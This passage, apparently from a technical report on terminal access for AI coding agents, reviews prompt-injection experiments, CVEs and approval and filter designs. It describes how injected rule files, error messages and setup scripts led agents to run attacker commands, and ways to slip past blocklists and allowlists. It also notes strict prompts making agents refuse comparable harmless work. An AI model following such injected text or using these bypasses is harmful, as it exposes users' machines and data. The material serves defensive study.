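Escape sequences can also produce input. Some request information from the terminal, such as the cursor position, and the terminal replies by sending bytes to the program as if someone had typed them. Full-screen programs need these replies. But if the request came from a hostile log line, the reply goes to whichever program reads input next, although neither the user nor the agent wrote it. Most replies have a fixed form that an outsider can't control. Some older terminals would also report the window's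 title, so an outsider could set the title with another escape sequence and have that text reach the shell as input. Widely used terminals now restrict this. A pseudo-terminal doesn't answer such requests by itself, so the risk depends on whether the harness simulates the rest of a terminal and which requests it answers.

For ordinary command output, a harness can remove escape sequences or display them as visible codes. psql displays them as codes in its default table layout, but a program such as cat prints a file's bytes unchanged. Output from full-screen programs is jumbled without the cursor movements, so the harness can instead interpret the sequences and show the same finished screen to the model and anyone supervising it. These measures don't remove instructions written in plain words, so they don't prevent untrusted text from persuading the model.

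### Success rates in experiments

#### Poisoned rule files

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested two widely used coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They placed each instruction in a rule file, which tells an assistant how to write code for a project. Developers often download these files from strangers. The team asked the assistants to reorganise the project's code according to the rules and let them run commands without approval. They ran each test once, for up to three minutes.

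In Cursor's automatic mode, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On the single project used to compare other combinations, the success rate for the same model differed considerably between products. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 69.1% of the attacks succeeded in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 41.1% in Copilot, the lowest of the comparison, and either 73.9% or 76.8% in Cursor (the paper gives both).

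The team counted an attack as successful even if the assistant carried out only part of it. They checked 339 results by hand and found that about 90% of the successful attacks had run in full.

These rates probably overstate how often an assistant would obey a stray instruction in a log or database row. Rule files are supposed to contain instructions, and the user had asked the assistant to follow this one. That may partly explain why the rates are so much higher than the 2% to 9% that Fu and colleagues found for a debugging document, though the two teams also used different models and wording.

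#### Hostile error messages

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used live error messages to attempt ten kinds of attack, such as sending out a fake SSH key, deleting the agent's history or installing an untrusted package. They tested five models on versions of the application in four programming languages, with 15 trials of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). A trial counted as a success only if the agent completed the action, not if it just described or printed a command.

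That experiment used mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. The team also tried the attacks on two commercial products whose default configurations allowed the actions to run without human approval. The attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same models had followed 84.7% and 98.0% of these attacks, respectively, in the research harness.

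The averages combine very different rates for individual instructions. Both products always followed the instruction to delete the agent's history but never followed the original instructions to change file permissions or add an SSH key.

Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, tested a similar attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. Many websites publish the credential for sending reports to Sentry because their visitors' browsers need it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Tenet sent false reports that contained a command and were formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. If a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent would read the false report and run the command.

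Tenet claimed an 85% success rate across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and said agents ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data. It also found 2,388 organisations whose credentials would have allowed the attack. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, and Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem in June 2026.

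The 85% is hard to interpret because Infosecurity Magazine doesn't explain whether it refers to companies, agents or individual attempts. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the result. But agents at real companies ran the test code, which is stronger evidence of practical risk than another laboratory success.

#### A package that fails on purpose

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), from Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, demonstrated an attack in which the agent never saw the harmful command. Hall and Engelbrecht built a normal-looking code repository and asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installed the project's package and tried to use it, but the package stopped with an error message that included an instruction to run a setup command first. Claude Code ran that command. The setup script then fetched a text record from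 the internet's domain name system and executed it, which gave the attacker a shell on the developer's machine with the same rights as the developer.

The repository itself contained no malicious command, and the attacker could change the fetched text at any time. Hall and Engelbrecht's single demonstration shows that the attack can work, but they give no success rate.

#### Evidence on write calls

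| Test | Source of the malicious text | Reported result | Did it test write calls? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | A rule file | 41% to 84% of 314 attacks, by product, model and project | No. The team recorded terminal commands |
| Fu and colleagues, research harness | A live error message | 94.8% of 3,000 trials | No. Each command was a new process |
| Fu and colleagues, commercial products | A live error message | 61.3% on Codex, 58.7% on Claude Code | Not separately. The team counted completed actions |
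| Tenet, in Infosecurity Magazine | A false error report | 85%, with the method of counting unclear | Not reported |
| Hall and Engelbrecht | A package's error message | One successful demonstration | No. The agent ran ordinary commands |

None of these tests measured how often an agent passes a malicious instruction to a program that is already running. Liu and colleagues' 2026 article repeats the team's earlier figures, so it doesn't measure this either. Their experiment used Visual Studio Code 1.102, a version from well before the editor gave its agent a write call.

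The results are still relevant to sessions, because a model must accept an instruction before choosing a tool to carry it out. A session could make the problem worse by giving a hostile program more chances to reply, as the live-service tests suggest. But a model might follow fewer malicious instructions in an open administrator's session than in a test project. An experiment could settle this by giving the same agent the same malicious text and comparing how often it follows the text through write calls and through one-shot commands.

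### Would a resistant model be enough?

If models could learn to ignore malicious instructions, developers might not need to bother with approvals, sandboxes or restricted accounts. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Untrusted text does harm only when the model follows a malicious instruction in it.
2. Training or better prompting can make a model ignore nearly all such instructions while still doing useful work.
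3. A model that resists attacks in tests will resist real attackers about as well.
4. The few attacks that still succeed will be rare enough to accept, given what each could do.

Relying on the model to resist hostile text has several advantages. Resistance works wherever the agent works, including on a remote machine that a local sandbox can't control, and it doesn't interrupt the user. A model can also use context to distinguish a deletion that the developer requested from one that a customer suggested, whereas a simple rule would allow or block both. Hostile text may also be rare. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, an attack will succeed in about one task in a million.

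#### Harm without a malicious instruction

Text that an agent copies into a program's input can change what the program does without persuading the model of anything. For example, an apostrophe in a delivery note can change a query. Mistakes can also happen without an attacker, as when a connection drops and a command goes to the wrong machine.

The failing package is a harder case because Claude Code followed the kind of instruction that many legitimate packages also print. A model trained to refuse such instructions could not install much ordinary software. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including scripts and anything those scripts fetch. This would help, but it adds a control on execution as well as relying on the model's judgement.

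#### Resistance and useful work

Fu and colleagues tested the second premise by adding security instructions to the model's prompt. A general warning that program output might be unsafe barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still followed 94.7% of the attacks. With the same warning, GPT-5.4-mini followed 66.0%. A strict policy against specific actions reduced the rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, respectively, but the agents also refused many comparable harmless requests, such as changing a file's permissions for a good reason. They completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of these requests.

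Refusals were less of a problem in *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which put detailed security rules in the prompts of six models. Agents declined only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. But they still carried out 43.6% of harmful execution requests, down from 67.4% without the rules. When the team wrote rules for just one kind of attack and tested only that kind, the rate fell to 14.5%.

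The two studies aren't directly comparable. Wu and colleagues gave agents openly harmful requests instead of hiding instructions in program output, and they measured refusals without checking whether the agents finished the work. Their ordinary tasks may also have required few of the sensitive actions the rules covered. Fu and colleagues chose harmless tasks that resembled the attacks, where a strict policy should cause the most trouble. Neither group changed the models' training, so better training might still improve on both results.

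#### Attackers who change the wording

The third premise is probably the weakest, because attackers can revise a message that fails. The commercial products had followed none of the original instructions to change file permissions. After Fu and colleagues rewrote the message in less explicit language with the same goal, the attack succeeded 46.7% of the time on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code.

Liu and colleagues found similar sensitivity with a set of 20 attacks. Fifteen succeeded with their standard wording, but none did after they removed the heading that presented the action as a required first step. A tester who used only the weaker wording could have concluded that the assistant was safe.

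Attackers can also automate the revisions. Xie, Liu and colleagues (*QueryIPI*, 2025) used a language model to rewrite a malicious tool description repeatedly, based on how the target agent responded to earlier versions. They tested simulated versions of five coding agents, all running Claude 4 Sonnet. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on average when refined against two sample user requests and 87% with eight, compared with 50% for an existing method. The attacker knew the agents' internal prompts, which makes the attack harder to resist, but such prompts often leak.

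*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the general case that stronger adaptive attacks, those designed around a particular defence, get past defences against prompt injection. A test with a fixed list of messages can find weaknesses, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who has time to experiment.

#### Many attempts

Even if attacks rarely succeed, the risk can add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is about 63%.

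| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Attempts can cost an attacker very little. At the shop, the delivery note reaches the agent even if the customer's payment fails, so the customer spends nothing. An attacker could also send one message to each of the 2,388 organisations that Tenet found exposed.

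Low rates are also hard to verify. If attacks fail in all 15 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A tester would need about 300 trials with no successful attack to show that the rate was below 1%, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

Real attempts are often not independent, so the 63% is only a guide. If an attacker sends the same note to 100 shops that use the same model, the results will probably be similar. In the extreme case, a given note either always works or never does. If 1% of notes work, sending one note to all 100 shops gives a 1% chance of any success. The average number of successes is one, as with independent attempts, but the attacker gets into either all 100 shops or none.

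An attacker who learns from failures has better odds than the formula gives, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. Attempts within one session also affect each other. If the agent reads 100 hostile notes in a single query result, the model processes them together, and their number might make it less likely to follow the instruction, or more likely. A developer who notices the first attempt can stop the session before there are any more.

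Whether the remaining risk is acceptable therefore depends on the session's rights as well as the model. A 1% success rate may be tolerable if the agent can only read a table of order errors, but it is much harder to accept when one success could delete every order the shop has, as in session 7.

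## What an approval covers

Because a model may follow a malicious instruction, many harnesses ask a person before they carry out a risky tool call. An approval is that person's decision, or the decision of a model acting for them, to let the call proceed. Suppose the shop's harness asked the developer before it started psql, and she clicked "Allow". Her agent has since read a delivery note in which someone recommends deleting today's orders, and it is about to type the deletion into session 7. The scope of her approval determines whether anyone sees that line before it reaches the database.

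### What a "yes" can refer to

| What she approves | In the shop's example | What can then happen without another question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One input | this line, to session 7, now | nothing else |
| A program's start | opening psql with the saved connection settings | either nothing more, or any input to session 7, depending on the harness |
| A kind of command | any command that begins with "psql", for this session or permanently | new connections to any database whose password is on her machine |
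| Everything | every tool call | anything her account can do |

Approval for a kind of command can allow far more than it seems to. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, limits very little, because Python can start other programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a rule as essentially equivalent to one that allows any shell command.

Approval to start a program is ambiguous. A developer may think she has only allowed the agent to open psql, while the harness treats her approval as permission for the agent to type anything into it.

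### CodeWhale's missing prompt

CodeWhale, formerly DeepSeek-TUI, is a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Its exec_shell tool starts a command, and its exec_shell_interact tool sends input to a shell that is already running. CodeWhale asked the user for approval before calling exec_shell but not before calling exec_shell_interact. This flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-75857.

An attack would start with the user approving an ordinary request to open a root shell, a database client or a login to another machine. Later, the agent would read a web page, tool result or file containing an outsider's instructions and follow them by writing commands into the open session. The commands would run with all the rights of the approved process, and the user would see no prompt. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Codewhale package* (2026), the user would have approved opening the shell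 once, for a stated purpose.

The cause was a wrong setting in the code for exec_shell_interact. Each CodeWhale tool reports whether it needs approval, and SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-75857* explains that the default for any tool that executes code is "Required". The code for exec_shell_interact replaced that default with "Auto", which made CodeWhale's engine skip the approval prompt whatever approval policy the user had chosen. GitLab also lists a flaw with the same cause in rlm_eval, a tool that runs Python code chosen by the model.

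VulnCheck's *CodeWhale before 0.8.64 Privilege Escalation via exec_shell_interact* (2026) gives the main facts:

- **Dates:** the flaw became public on July 16, 2026, and VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the identifier, published its record on August 18.
- **Affected versions:** CodeWhale from 0.8.41 up to, but not including, 0.8.64. The record also lists packages under the old name, from 0.3.10 up to 0.8.41, which its short description leaves out.
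- **Severity:** 7.3 out of 10 on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 7.0 on version 3.1. Both count as high.
- **Repair:** version 0.8.64.

Both scores come from VulnCheck. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had not added its own in *CVE-2026-75857 Detail* (2026). VulnCheck rated the possible damage as high but the attack as complex, presumably because it works only when a suitable session is open and the agent follows the outsider's text. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a proof of concept existed but reported no real attacks.

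Version 0.8.64 was available by June 23, so users who updated promptly had the fix more than three weeks before the disclosure. According to CodeWhale's instructions to its model in that version, any shell execution requires approval first. VulnCheck links to the code change without describing it, but the simplest fix would be to remove the "Auto" setting and let the default apply.

CodeWhale had already had two similar problems. GitHub's *CVE-2026-45374* (2026) describes how a user could approve what looked like a harmless task description and so start a second agent with unrestricted shell access. The developer fixed this in version 0.8.26. Before version 0.8.23, CodeWhale also ran a project's tests without asking, although test code can run any shell command, according to GitHub's *CVE-2026-45311* (2026). In all these cases, CodeWhale decided whether to ask for approval based on the kind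 of tool call, but the call's name was a poor guide to what could run afterwards.

Fixing one tool at a time leaves room for the same mistake in the next tool. CodeWhale already had a better rule for some settings, which let a project file make the approval policy stricter but not looser. If the engine had applied the same rule to tools, exec_shell_interact could not have weakened the default.

### Does approving the start approve the session?

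CodeWhale's old behaviour has a reasonable defence. A user who approves a database client knows which program it is and expects the agent to send it queries, so she has already agreed to the queries and a second prompt would be redundant.

But she may know the program's name without knowing what it's allowed to do. If the prompt shows only "psql", she can't see that the saved settings will connect it to the live database as the owner. An agent may also be able to use a program that she never approved it to start. According to GitHub (2026), the Visual Studio Code releases of April and early May 2026 gave agents read and write access to any open terminal, including those the developer had opened for her own work, perhaps with a login to a production server.

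After the user approves input to one program, a different program with different rights may also end up reading it. For example, a remote login may drop back to the local shell, or one line sent to psql may open a shell on the user's machine.

The claim about purpose is the weakest part of the defence, since prompt injection aims to make an agent's input serve someone else's purpose. The claim can also fail without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. Reviewer models, which judge actions in place of a person, make a related mistake. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous actions that Anthropic's reviewer had let through. In most cases, the reviewer had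 identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

When a user approves the start of an interactive session, such as a Python session, the input to it doesn't exist yet, and the agent may write that input after reading a stranger's text. Approving an ordinary command can also authorise code the user hasn't read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. That code exists when the user approves it, though, so she can read it, and the harness can check that nobody has changed it since.

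The defence does work when the session has few rights. If psql connects with a read-only role and runs under an account that can't reach anything valuable, the developer can decide at the start whether she would accept the worst that any input could do, without predicting what the agent will type. With the owner's account, approving the start this way would mean accepting that every order could be lost.

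### Asking before every write

The opposite rule is to ask before each write call, which isn't hard to build. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, can already require a person's approval for individual key presses and mouse clicks while other actions run automatically (UK AISI, *Tool Approval*). But inputs such as "y", "next" or the Down key are hard for the person to judge.

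Such inputs are hard to interpret without the session's history, as the earlier example of "COMMIT" showed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem for approvals, because the information needed to judge an action "may not be located in the action". In OpenClaw, pasting text and pressing Enter can be separate calls, so an approval prompt for the second call alone would show only the Enter key.

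The number of prompts would grow quickly, since the agent in the earlier debugging example needed five writes to inspect one variable. Harnesses already produce enough prompts that Microsoft has redesigned how people answer them. According to Visual Studio Magazine (2026), version 1.116 of Visual Studio Code added an experimental "carousel" for going through several tool calls without scrolling back through the conversation.

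#### Evidence on approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after approving many of them. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on it, from Claude Code users and a controlled study in 2026. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

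| What Anthropic measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Permission prompts that users approved, earlier figure | 93% |
| Permission prompts that users approved, August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Dangerous commands that testers blocked | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| The same, early in a session | about 17% |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. The controlled study is better evidence, but its testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automatic reviewer.

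Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures, and most might remain even with fewer prompts. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may have expected prompts in a test to be harmless.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which more approval requests lead to a worse outcome. One harness shows its user five requests, and another shows hundreds. By the time a malicious action appears, the second user is clicking "Approve" out of habit, while the first still reads each request. But the first user can catch the malicious action only if it is one of the five that require approval.

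If a tired developer has even a 5% chance of stopping a harmful line, asking her about that write is safer than not asking. The stronger objection to asking every time is that people respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

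*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 user reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information. Some reports involved both problems. Users accepted the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

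Attackers can also cause fatigue deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down. A program under an outsider's control could do this by printing a long series of harmless questions before a dangerous one.

Under a rule between these extremes, the harness would ask for approval of complete lines or statements instead of individual writes. The agent could type and correct a query freely, and the harness would ask before the agent submitted it. The harness would also ask again if the session moved to another program, account or machine. This rule wouldn't work for pagers and editors that act on single keys, and the harness would still need a way to tell which submitted lines need approval.

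### How four products scope and store approvals

The documentation for four widely used products explains approvals for starting commands in some detail, but none of the pages below describes a separate approval for sending input to a session that is already open.

| Product | What a user can approve | Where the choice is saved | Documented separate question for input to an open session? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
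| Visual Studio Code | an exact command or a prefix, once, for the session or always | user settings, with separate approvals for remote sessions | no |
| Copilot CLI | a tool or command once, for the session, or for the current repository or folder | permissions-config.json | no |
| Codex | actions that leave the sandbox, use the network or fall outside a trusted set of commands | the policy for when to ask is in config.toml | no |
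| OpenClaw | a command once, or a program always, optionally with particular arguments | exec-approvals.json, on the machine that runs the command | no |

#### Visual Studio Code

According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the editor runs common read-only commands automatically and asks before running risky ones. If a user approves the prefix "npm run build", the approval also covers later commands that start with that prefix but have different arguments. Microsoft warns that automatic approval for terminal commands is "not a security boundary", partly because the editor may misread a command.

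These rules match the text of shell commands, so they don't fit input to other programs very well. The word "yes" has no meaningful prefix, and a line of SQL isn't a shell command. Microsoft also provides a setting that always requires manual approval for a particular tool. It might work for send_to_terminal, the tool for typing into terminals, but the page doesn't mention that tool.

#### Copilot CLI

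Copilot CLI is GitHub's coding agent for the terminal. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that a user can allow all git commands but deny the one that uploads code, and that a denial overrides any saved approval. The examples again identify commands by name, and none shows how the rules would apply to a git command typed into a shell that is already open.

#### Codex

Codex relies more on its sandbox, which limits the files and networks a process can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex, in its usual configuration, runs commands inside the sandbox without asking and asks when one needs to go outside it. Once the user approves a process that runs outside the sandbox or uses the network, such as a login to another machine, the process keeps that access while it stays open. The page doesn't mention write_stdin, so it doesn't make clear whether each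 later line of input needs its own approval.

#### OpenClaw

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a strict mode for code that appears on the command line. In this mode, if the agent starts Python with code as an argument, OpenClaw requires the user's approval, even if she has already allowed Python. The page doesn't describe a similar rule for the same code typed into Python after it starts.

According to the advanced page, OpenClaw treats standard input differently for different programs. It lets a few text filters, such as cut, run without an entry on the user's list of allowed commands because they can only process the text they receive. It warns users not to add interpreters to that group. The same distinction would make sense for write calls, so that an agent could send input to a text filter without approval but would need approval to send it to an interpreter.

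These products may show an approval prompt for input to a running program even though their documentation doesn't describe one. A user can check by approving a Python session and telling the agent to type a simple sum into it. If no second prompt appears, the first approval covered at least that input.

### Binding an approval to what will run

An approval for one exact command can cover the wrong thing if the harness doesn't record something that affects how the command runs. When OpenClaw asks about a command on another connected machine, it records the working directory, the exact arguments, any changes to environment variables and, where it can, the location of the program. It rejects the run if the command, directory, agent or session changes after the request. It also tries to record a script file, and refuses to run it if it changes before execution.

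In early 2026, a flaw in OpenClaw left a gap in that record. OpenClaw processed the names of environment variables once for the approval and again for execution, but the two steps treated some names differently. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), certain names in a Windows-compatible form could be missing from the approval and still reach the program. An attacker could therefore choose settings for a command, and the user would approve the command without seeing them.

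GitHub published the advisory on April 7, 2026, with a medium severity score of 6.9. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.4.1, and version 2026.4.2 fixed it by processing the names the same way in both steps. OpenClaw version 2026.2.23 had already repaired a similar mismatch. According to GitHub's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q*, that earlier repair made OpenClaw work out the final arguments once and use them for both the check and the run, including when one program starts another.

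An approval for input to a session would also have to cover the waiting program, any unfinished text and the rest of the session's state. Some of this can change while the approval prompt is on the developer's screen, and the harness can't freeze it as it can freeze a list of arguments.

The harness could still check for new output or a different foreground process when the approval arrives, and refuse to send the input if it finds either. This would follow OpenClaw's treatment of changed commands. A clock or progress bar would cause needless refusals, so the harness might compare only the program prompt and the lines around it.

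### What a good approval request would show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared how agents present approval requests and found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. For the deletion in session 7, that line would contain valid SQL and might look like ordinary maintenance. A better request would give the developer enough information to see what is wrong with the deletion.

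| Part of the request | What it would show for session 7 |
| --- | --- |
| Process | psql, connected to the shop's live database |
| Rights | the owner's account, which can change or delete every order; psql can also run programs on this computer |
| Recent screen | the last few lines, ending at psql's ready sign, with no transaction open |
| Exact input | the whole deletion statement and the line break that submits it |
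| Likely source | the user asked why orders were failing and did not ask for a deletion; the agent has since read about 40 delivery notes written by customers |

The harness should identify the process by querying the operating system, not by reading the screen. It could look up the database role's rights through a separate connection, without typing into the session. For a remote login, the approval request should list the remote program as unknown.

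The screen needs a clear border and a label so that untrusted output can't be mistaken for part of the approval request. The input should include any unfinished text from earlier writes, with tabs, line breaks and control keys shown by name.

The likely source of the input is the hardest part to provide. A harness can detect copying by searching recent outside text for words that also appear in the input. But this search may find no match if the agent wrote its own statement in response to a note it read. The harness can still list the outside text the agent has read since the user's last message and show the original request next to the proposed input.

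The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, because an agent that has accepted a note's false account of the payment problem would probably repeat it as the reason for the deletion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. A request that includes the agent's explanation should label it as the agent's.

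The developer also needs more choices than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a system from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The system lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. With those options, the developer could change the deletion into a query that counts the rows it would have removed, or reject it and have the agent reconnect with a read-only role.

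Little direct evidence shows that a fuller request would lead to better decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, perhaps because people pay more attention when they can see the purpose of the work. They may also reject plans because they want a different design, which is unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not examined how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

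Fuller requests also take longer to read, so answering one for every query would be tiring. In the shop's case, the developer could let the agent query freely through a read-only session and have the harness show the full request only when the agent needs the owner's account. Finding the cause of the failed orders would then require no further approvals, and the deletion would produce a single prompt.

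## Filters and reviewer models that check the text

Few developers would read hundreds of approval requests carefully, so many harnesses use software to decide which calls can run without asking the developer. The software may compare the agent's text with a list or pass it to a second language model. In the shop example, it would have to catch a line that deletes orders when the developer only asked why orders were failing.

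### What each check inspects

| Check | What it inspects | What it does with the deletion in session 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist | whether the text contains a forbidden word or command | stops it if the list includes SQL's word for deleting rows |
| Allowlist | whether the command is on a list of permitted ones | stops it unless the list permits deletions |
| Command parser | the structure of the text, to find each command in it | finds the deletion, if it can parse SQL |
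| Reviewer model | the proposed action and part of the conversation | compares the deletion with what the developer asked for |

A parser only finds the commands, so it needs a blocklist or an allowlist to decide whether they may run. All four checks happen before the text reaches the program, so they must predict what the program will do with it. The read-only database role described earlier requires no prediction, because the server itself rejects the deletion.

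### Why forbidden strings can't limit a language

Whoever writes a blocklist has to anticipate every harmful command and every way to write it. Suppose the developer forbids the SQL word "DELETE" to protect the orders table. TRUNCATE can still empty the table, DROP can remove it, and UPDATE can overwrite every row. If she forbids all four words, the filter also blocks a harmless search for delivery notes that contain "update". It still misses a deletion that someone saved earlier as a database function, because the agent can run the function by writing only its name.

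A shell gives the agent even more ways to write a command because it is a programming language. A single line can build a command's name from smaller pieces while it runs, so the forbidden string never appears in the text that the filter checks. A better filter could catch some of these cases, but Rice's theorem rules out any method that correctly predicts from the text what every program will do. A filter can refuse whatever it can't analyse, but then it works more like an allowlist.

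A short blocklist gave the terminal server terminal-controller-mcp little protection. According to Pico (2026), in *[CVE REQUEST] terminal-controller-mcp*, the server's only security control was a list of two forbidden strings. It blocked only literal matches and passed everything else to bash, so anyone who could influence the model could get a forbidden command through by having it written in another form. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61492* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

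That record lists only version 0.1.7, but Pico says the flaw affects every version up to the last, 0.1.9. The developer archived the project around June 2025, and Pico expects no fix. Pico's post asked for a CVE identifier in April 2026, apparently without knowing that one existed. Tenable's *CVE-2025-61492* (2026) and Pico's post cite the same public bug report from September 2025, so they describe the same flaw.

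### Desktop Commander's guardrails

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that gives a model access to a computer's terminal and files. It has a blocklist of commands and a setting that restricts the model to certain folders. In October 2025, three advisories described ways around these limits in versions up to 0.2.13:

- **Links to other folders.** NVD's *CVE-2025-11489* concerns symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another location. A link could lead the server's file tools to a file outside the permitted folders.
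- **Full locations.** INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11490* (2025) concerns the code that works out a command's name. The blocklist could miss a program if the command gave its full location on the disk.
- **Nested commands.** The third flaw, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11491* (2025), was also in the command checker. As crem (2025) reported in *wonderwhy-er DesktopCommanderMCP 0.2.13 Improper Neutralization*, the checker did not examine a blocked command inside a permitted one.

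The first flaw has a low severity score and the other two have medium scores. On version 3 of the scoring system, the two command flaws score 6.3, compared with 10.0 for terminal-controller-mcp. In each case an attacker could run commands that the list was supposed to block, so the scorers probably assumed different amounts of damage.

Desktop Commander's developers replied that the restrictions were guardrails to keep a model close to what the user wants, "rather than hardened security boundaries". For users who put security first, they recommended running the server in Docker, which isolates it from the rest of the machine.

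A blocklist may prevent many accidents, even though an attacker can get around it. A model that misunderstands a request will usually write a command in its ordinary form, which the list can catch.

Their reply about full locations is less convincing. They wondered why a user would ask the model to get around the restrictions, but the request may come from a stranger's text. They also said they had heard no reports of the problem in real work, which suggests that it rarely happens by accident but gives little reassurance about attacks.

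Desktop Commander's *Security Policy* lists these weaknesses and the more basic problem that terminal commands can reach files outside the permitted folders. Fixing the link flaw would therefore not protect those files from an agent that can use the terminal.

The developers have since tightened the restrictions. A later copy of the product's description on TypingMind lists protection against misuse of links and evasion of the blocklist, but still recommends Docker for full isolation. NVD's record labels the product unsupported. This seems to be a mistake, because GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Wonderwhy-Er/Desktop-Commander package* includes a flaw that the developers fixed in 2026.

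### Allowlists, parsers and permitted programs

An allowlist is safer than a blocklist when its author forgets a command, because the agent can't run that command, which is inconvenient but does no damage. The harness still has to find all the commands in the text before it can check them against the list.

Another terminal server, cli-mcp-server, failed at this step. According to VulnCheck's *cli-mcp-server 0.2.5 Command Allowlist Bypass via Shell Substitution*, the server did not check commands nested inside other commands against its allowlist when the user had enabled shell operators, the symbols that combine commands. VulnCheck rated the flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10.

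A parser can find nested commands by breaking up the line as the shell would, but if the two interpret a symbol differently, the parser may approve one command while the shell runs another. A harness can avoid much of this problem by starting the program directly, without a shell, so that the symbols have no special meaning.

Even then, a permitted program may be able to run code. In October 2025, *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, from the security company Trail of Bits, described attacks on three popular agents. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that outsiders run their own code on someone else's machine.) The company did not name the agents because their developers were still dealing with the flaws. The agents could use familiar programs, such as file-search tools, without approval. Many such programs have options that start another program or write a file, and the harnesses did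 not check these options thoroughly.

1. One agent could run a test tool with any options, including one that chose which program would carry out the tests.
2. Another agent's harness blocked the best-known dangerous options and asked a person before creating files. Trail of Bits found two permitted programs with unchecked options, and used one to write a file and the other to run it.
3. The third agent used a handler, which is code that builds a command from the values a model supplies. The model supplied what looked like search text, but the handler put it where the search program would read it as an option.

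Each attack needed only one prompt. Trail of Bits concluded that filtering every dangerous combination of options is impractical and recommended a sandbox as the main defence. If a developer can't use one, the company prefers handlers to a list of permitted program names. The handler should insert a separator before the model's text so the program treats everything after it as a value.

Like quoting, the separator is little help with a write call, where the model usually supplies the whole line.

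### Commands spread over several writes

A filter for write calls needs different rules for different programs, since a list of shell commands is of little use in psql or a text editor. The harness could check the foreground process to help choose the rules, but this check has the limits described earlier.

A command may also arrive in pieces. Suppose a filter looks for the word SELECT, which begins most SQL queries, and the agent counts the shop's orders using four write calls:

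| Write call | Text sent | What happens in psql |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | SEL | the letters wait on the input line |
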